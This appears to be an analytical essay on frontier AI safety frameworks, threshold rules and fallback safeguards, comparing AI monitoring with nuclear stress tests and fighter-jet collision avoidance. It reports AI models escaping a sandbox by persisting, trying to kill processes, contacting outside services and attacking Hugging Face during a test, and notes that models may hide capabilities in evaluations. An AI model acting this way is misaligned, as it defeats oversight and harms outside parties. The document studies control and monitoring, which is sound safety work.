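Until a model reaches a threshold, its developer can argue that it is safe because it can't cause the harm in question. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call this an inability argument. They distinguish it from a control argument (that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it) and an alignment argument (that the model is unlikely to try).

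Google DeepMind uses an inability argument for every model that reaches none of its thresholds. It considers such a model an acceptable risk for further development and release, because the model should be unable to contribute substantially to severe harm.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, if correct, holds under many conditions. A model that can't help design a weapon won't do so after a jailbreak, when prompted in Swahili, or when someone steals it and runs it without a safety classifier. The argument is limited mainly by the model's capability, which developers are working hard to increase.

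An inability argument can also stop holding without a new model, because people find better ways to use the existing one. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Models might also hide dangerous abilities during tests, as Stelling and colleagues note. A developer can lose the ability to make the argument before anyone shows that the model is dangerous. Failing an easier test can show that a model is below a threshold. If the model passes, the developer no longer has that evidence, but the pass doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold. Astra was in this position between 7 August and 1 September.

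In early 2025, some researchers predicted that inability arguments would soon fail. Developers' announcements since then mostly bear this out.

| Date | Developer and area | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI, biology | Models were approaching the High threshold |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, cyber | OpenAI released the first model it treated as High |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, AI research | Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but ruling it out was getting harder |
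| September 2026 | OpenAI, cyber | Astra was Critical |

The safeguards that several companies added against biological weapons in 2025 also fit this pattern. But the arguments that models fall below capability thresholds have failed one threshold at a time. A model may be able to help a novice make a known weapon but not to replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. In February Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, although it said the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

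Anthropic describes how the argument in a safety case might change as models improve. A safety case about sabotage by an AI system can at first rely heavily on what the model can't do. Later it would probably combine monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people. Tests of what the model can't do would still be used, but they would support a narrower claim, such as that the model can't commit sabotage without someone noticing.

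OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra has a similar structure. It relies on refusals, classifiers and limited access to protect against criminals, and on training, with monitoring as a second layer, to protect against harmful actions by Astra itself.

Control and alignment arguments depend on more conditions than the inability argument they replace. Suppose a control argument holds only if a classifier screens every answer, attackers can't reliably get past it, staff respond to alarms in time, and nobody steals the model. If each condition independently has a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 81 percent. Alignment arguments also require that the model behaves in real use as it did in tests.

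OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new behaviour at each level of capability makes them harder to get right than in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them.

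OpenAI's framework for legal compliance also requires staff to record why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. This record resembles the "declaration of limitation" that investigators recommended after the Ariane 5 rocket broke up. It could help a great deal if someone keeps checking whether any of those conditions have arisen.

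### Which attackers the rules cover

A developer that relies on control has to decide which attackers to plan for. For theft of model weights, companies often refer to five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. Each level corresponds to the strongest attackers it should probably be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
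| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | The leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

Google DeepMind's standard for misuse risks, "Security Level 2+", consists of RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update. The framework also lets the company accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models.

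Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard explicitly excludes some attackers from its scope. At first it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state in May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard.

Anthropic gives two reasons. First, the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft is. Second, few employees would be capable of stealing the model. The first reason is only partly convincing, because a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model, and one capable employee could be enough for that to happen.

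Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly at RAND's level 4 for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. Its own plan for such a model promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. Anyone who reads the industry recommendation as a description of Anthropic's defences will therefore overestimate how capable an attacker those defences are meant to stop.

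### An outside assessment

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could fill many of their gaps with practices their competitors already use.

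Most companies scored close to zero on searching for risks that nobody has identified yet. T2 Laboratories would have needed such a search to find its second reaction. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. At least one framework scored 10 percent on stating the assumptions behind its safety arguments, so a reader would have trouble telling when those arguments no longer apply.

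The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks. Scoring involves judgement, though SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

### Are threshold rules worth having?

Thresholds let a developer skip expensive safeguards on weak models while committing in advance to protect stronger ones. People can agree on a threshold before a valuable product depends on it. Anthropic considers the pressure such commitments put on its staff one of its policy's past successes. The Astra case is some of the best evidence that such rules work, because OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to meet a standard it had already published. We can't know what it would have done without the standard, especially so soon after the Hugging Face intrusion.

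Critics say the thresholds are vague and leave too much to the developer. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final say.

Even a threshold with numbers can be hard to apply. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if, among other things, AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. It acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

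Critics also object that developers change the rules as their models get close to triggering them. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone.

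Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also argues that fixed lists of controls are too rigid because methods go out of date. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, and that it can't always know in advance which safeguards a future model will need.

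Anthropic's commitment to pause now depends on its competitors. The company commits to delaying a model that crosses its AI research threshold if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to a delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. But a company has the most reason to cut corners in a close race, so the firm commitments are missing when they might be needed most.

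Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their risk against one another's. Anthropic has added some protection by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on such a comparison. At least 200 employees also see each report unredacted. Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it.

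California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The threat of fines may make these frameworks harder to ignore, but it may also encourage companies to promise less in them.

### A wait between models

A rule that relies on periodic tests becomes weaker if AI starts to speed up its own development. Suppose a developer tests every six months, and its models' effective compute grows fourfold in that time. A sixfold buffer between the alert level and the threshold is then enough. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows sixteenfold between tests, and a model can go from below the alert level to far past the threshold before anyone tests it again.

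On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the limits on self-improvement, a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI*, a newsletter post citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026).

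Anthropic will initially wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI reached a firm conclusion 25 days after its first announcement about Astra, so a 14-day wait would have been too short, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would have been long enough. A wait of either length helps only if the developer's tests can reveal the danger. Neither would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because those agents were taking a test, not building their successors.

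The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Fourteen days for each would add only 84 days.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. They disagree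 partly about what developers still have to do. A few months may be enough to test and strengthen the kinds of safeguard developers already have, as OpenAI did for Astra, but Lifland doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligence within a year or two.

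## Trials of ways to detect an edge and fall back safely

A developer can try to widen a safeguard's operating regime, get warning before conditions leave it, or limit the harm once they have. Nuclear regulators, the US Air Force and OpenAI have tried versions of all three. These methods have the best record in fighter aircraft, where the danger of hitting the ground is simple to define.

### Stress tests of European reactors

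After the Fukushima accident, the 15 EU countries with nuclear plants, along with Switzerland and Ukraine, examined how their reactors would respond to conditions worse than the design basis. In these "stress tests", plant operators assessed their own reactors, national regulators checked the results, and more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then checked the regulators' work.

The instructions told operators to assume that a disaster had happened and work out the consequences. For floods, they had to start with a water level above the design basis, raise it in steps and note where a small rise caused a large loss of protection. For power cuts, they had to assume that the supply had failed, whatever the cause, and calculate how much time the staff would have to respond. This avoids a weakness of the design basis, because engineers can work out what a flood would do without knowing how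 likely it is.

The calculations for power cuts mostly followed the instructions. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) gives typical times after a plant loses all alternating current and nobody intervenes.

| Reactor or fuel | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | Fuel overheats | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor, running | Fuel overheats | 1–4 hours |
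| Pressurised water reactor, opened for refuelling a few days after shutdown | Fuel overheats | 1–3 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | Fuel overheats | About 10 hours |
| Storage pool holding a whole reactor core | Water no longer covers the fuel | 7–9 hours |

These times are deliberately pessimistic. The batteries that run instruments and emergency lighting were typically designed to last one to three hours, but some plants tested theirs and found that six to nine hours was more realistic.

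The search for cliff edges in floods and earthquakes went much worse. Only a few countries raised the assumed flood level in steps. Many argued that a flood above the design basis was too unlikely to consider. For earthquakes, nearly half the countries cited general safety margins instead of calculating the margins of their own plants.

The argument from rarity is weaker when many sites are at risk. Good practice is to design for a hazard expected once in 10,000 years, which leaves one site with a 0.4 percent chance of a worse flood in 40 years. If the EU's 58 sites all used that standard and their floods were independent, there was about a 21 percent chance that at least one would have a worse flood over the same period. That site's safety margin might protect it, but its operators would know that only if they had looked for the cliff edge.

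National regulators found no technical reason to close any plant, according to the European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012). But practically every plant needed improvements, and hundreds were identified in total. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the means of removing heat. The Commission estimated that the upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

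Some upgrades widened the operating regime, for example by raising the openings into rooms that hold safety equipment. Others limited harm when conditions went beyond that regime. More than a third of European plants had adopted a "hardened core", a small independent set of equipment built to survive earthquakes and floods well beyond the design basis. Seven countries already had mobile equipment such as diesel generators, and most of the others planned to buy some.

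Mobile equipment also has an operating regime. The Stress Test Peer Review Board recommended storing it where it would survive the disaster that made it necessary. US plants adopted a similar approach, called FLEX, after a 2012 order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each plant keeps portable pumps and generators, and two national depots can deliver more within 24 hours. A reactor that needed equipment within an hour would still depend on what is already on site.

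The stress tests relied on calculations and inspections, so they are weaker evidence than the EBR-II experiments, in which engineers actually cut off the cooling. Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) also argued that some regulators were not independent, which cast doubt on how thorough and impartial the process was. The gaps in the flood assessments partly support this criticism, although the official peer reviewers reported those gaps themselves.

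Reactor designers now also assess "design extension conditions", a set of accidents beyond the design basis to which they may apply less strict criteria. Liu (2025), in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, considers this insufficient for events that nobody foresaw. A longer list of accidents moves the edge further out, but it still includes only accidents that designers have thought of.

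### Switching to a simpler system

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a way of using complicated software that nobody can fully verify. It works as follows:

1. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions.
2. Engineers build a second controller, simple enough to analyse completely.
3. They calculate the safe region, meaning every state from which the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety.
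4. A monitor checks, many times a second, whether the machine could leave that region before the next check.
5. If it could, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well inside the region again.

Suppose complex software is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and the simple controller can only brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex software, but they must make the simple controller take over when the lorry is 40 + 2 = 42 metres away.

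The engineers do have to know how well the car can brake. On ice, the car might slow by only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. If the simple controller still took over at 42 metres, the car would hit the lorry at about 56 km/h. The engineers could set it to take over at 102 metres in all weather, but on dry roads it would then often brake when the main software had the situation under control. Simplex limits harm when the complex software leaves its operating regime, but unnecessary takeovers reduce performance.

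Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards of this kind, which enforce a region of safe operation, for systems with components that engineers can't fully verify. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, enforces limits on quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow without needing to track the core in detail. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such designs in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which the two compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse", and on weaker methods such as red-teaming.

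Engineers may be able to define a safe region for an AI agent that controls a machine or a network connection. Defining one for a chatbot is much harder, because there is no equivalent of a measurement like the distance to a lorry. A chatbot can fall back on refusing to answer, but it first needs a reliable way to detect when to do so.

### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US F-16 fighters works much like Simplex, with the pilot as the complex controller. The software compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continually calculates an emergency recovery path. If waiting any longer would make the recovery fail, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It works even if the pilot is unconscious, but a conscious pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

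*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses to flying an intact aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on some F-16s in 2014. By July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory had credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. That is about two pilots a year, so the system seems to be preventing deaths at roughly the rate they used to happen. The comparison is rough, because the number of aircraft and the kind of flying changed. The highest count, 13 pilots in 12 incidents, comes from *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

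Calling a recovery a "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and it is most convincing when the pilot could do nothing. Popular Science describes two incidents over Nevada in 2020 in which a pilot passed out from the forces of a hard manoeuvre and the software recovered the aircraft.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths. To check that figure, we would need to know how many crashes the system failed to prevent as well as how many it prevented. We would also need the number of unnecessary pull-ups, since pilots are likely to switch off a system that interrupts them in low flight or combat. The designers ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so the system acts as late as it safely can.

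The system's task is unusually easy because the ground does not move, engineers know how an F-16 flies, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move, and the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners developed a separate system for that. The closest match among AI safeguards is probably a block on network connections, which works without interpreting the meaning of messages.

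### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A fallback for a classifier or chatbot needs a signal that an input is unlike those the developer tested. One simple detector uses the model's confidence. If an image classifier gives its top label a probability of 40 percent, the image may show something new. Another kind records the model's internal activity on familiar inputs and measures how far the activity for each new input is from the average. A third uses a separate model to estimate how probable an input is.

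Each detector produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. Researchers often set this threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, this threshold can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 1,000 of them unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80 percent of those. It raises 800 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. If every alarm led to a refusal, the service would refuse one in twenty familiar requests.

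A detector that combines many features can also miss a large change in one of them. Suppose it records 1,000 independent features of a model's activity, each with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs, and adds up the squared distances from their averages. The total for familiar inputs averages about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a new kind of input shifts one feature by 5 standard deviations, the total rises by only about 25 on average. With the alarm set at the usual level, which flags 5 percent of familiar inputs, the detector would flag about 14 percent of the new ones. A detector that measured only the shifted feature would flag nearly all of them, but it would miss changes in the other 999.

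A detector also works only within a certain operating regime, because developers set it up using particular data. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The models then assigned a higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the kind of photograph they had trained on. The pictures of house numbers are smoother, and the models could predict them easily.

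Text has similar problems, as the lower harmfulness scores in rarely used languages showed. A single overall error rate would hide such a gap.

Attackers can also look for harmful requests that seem familiar. An unfamiliar input may be harmless, such as a question about a new medicine. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs therefore catch only some edges, and they are most useful where a false alarm does little harm, for instance if it only sends a request to a slower, more careful check.

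### Replaying known failures

OpenAI tested new safeguards on the research model that had got past its sandbox by persisting. Staff put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, with a monitor that followed the whole session. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity.

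OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed. If the set had included 20 serious cases and the monitor had caught them all, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 14 percent. The model also did not always misbehave in the same way when replayed, partly because staff could not recreate every environment exactly. The designers already knew about these failures when they built the monitor, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences tuned to known attacks could fail almost completely against new ones.

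The severity ratings may also partly reflect luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. A reviewer would call this case minor based on its outcome, but might rate it as more serious based on what the model attempted.

OpenAI restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. The monitor warns of misbehaviour and limits harm by pausing the session until the user reviews it. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, so the model behaved as intended over a wider range.

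The monitor could help only where it was running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was then concentrating monitoring on its internal use of frontier models and on frontier training, which it considered the highest risks. OpenAI did not monitor every test in which models used tools, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

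### Offline training and a faster halt

In October 2026, OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI set out the full arrangement that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm.

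OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break through the barriers. These live stress tests can find an edge before a model in training does. But failed attempts are evidence only about attackers as capable as the models making them, so OpenAI has to repeat the tests with each new generation.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes a slow response to an incident on 20 September. An agent in training sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert had top priority, they missed the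 deadline by a wide margin.

OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35 seconds are not directly comparable with the 2.5 hours, because the 2.5 hours probably included time for people to investigate and decide, which a faster switch does not shorten.

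Many agents running together can take many actions in the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take about 35,000 actions in that time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from a stored permission check.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the halting system breaks down. This is fail-safe for research, where an interrupted job wastes money but seldom hurts anyone. It would not suit a driverless taxi or a reactor's cooling valves, because stopping the taxi or closing the valves can do harm.

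These measures limit what a model can do once other safeguards have failed, and they are expensive. Monitoring adds 20 percent overhead, but only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. The measures have also delayed training runs, and research tasks now have to work without live web pages.

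### Checking assumptions after release

A safety case relies on assumptions that can become false after the model is in use. For each important assumption, a developer can choose a measurement, set a limit for it in advance, and reopen the safety case if the measurement passes that limit. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. The incidents at Waymo and OpenAI suggest what some of these indicators might be.

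| Assumption | Indicator | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff can keep up with requests from driverless taxis | Time a car waits for an answer | Waits longer than the tested maximum |
| Agents in a test can't reach the internet | Outside connections from the test machines | Any connection |
| A classifier screens every answer | Answers with no record of screening | Any unscreened answer |
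| Users' conversations are about as long as the tested ones | Share of conversations longer than any tested | More than 1 percent |

An indicator tied to an assumption can change how people interpret an alarm. If OpenAI had written in its instructions that any outside connection disproved the case for running a test, responders would have had less reason to dismiss the 27 June alarm as normal for a hacking exercise.

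Indicators warn of an edge but don't move it. They also take staff time. If a developer checks 20 indicators every week, and each has a 1 percent chance of passing its limit by accident, staff will investigate about ten false alarms a year. That seems manageable for a large company. Indicators that allow no exceptions, such as the one for outside connections, avoid false alarms if the measurement is reliable. Like formal models, indicators cover only the assumptions a developer knows about.

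OpenAI has taken two steps in this direction, though neither amounts to a list of assumptions and their limits. Its guidelines for safety documents on frontier training include investigations of misalignment incidents, and it expects to revise the guidelines as it learns more. It also reviews past alerts from a model's internal use to check whether the model's behaviour has changed.

The nuclear industry has a longer record of rechecking its safeguards. European plants undergo a full safety review about every ten years, and the Stress Test Peer Review Board found that these reviews had led to real improvements. EU law has since added recurring reviews by experts from other countries, largely inspired by the stress tests, according to the European Commission (2018). The first of these reviews covered ageing equipment, which can use up a plant's safety margin even if its design doesn't change.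 Ten years between reviews would be far too long for AI developers, who may release several models in one year.

Finding a failed assumption doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. The stress tests showed that, decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, many plants still lacked protections that countries had agreed on after those accidents. A developer's rules would therefore also need to specify who must act when an indicator passes its limit, how soon, and what must stop in the meantime.
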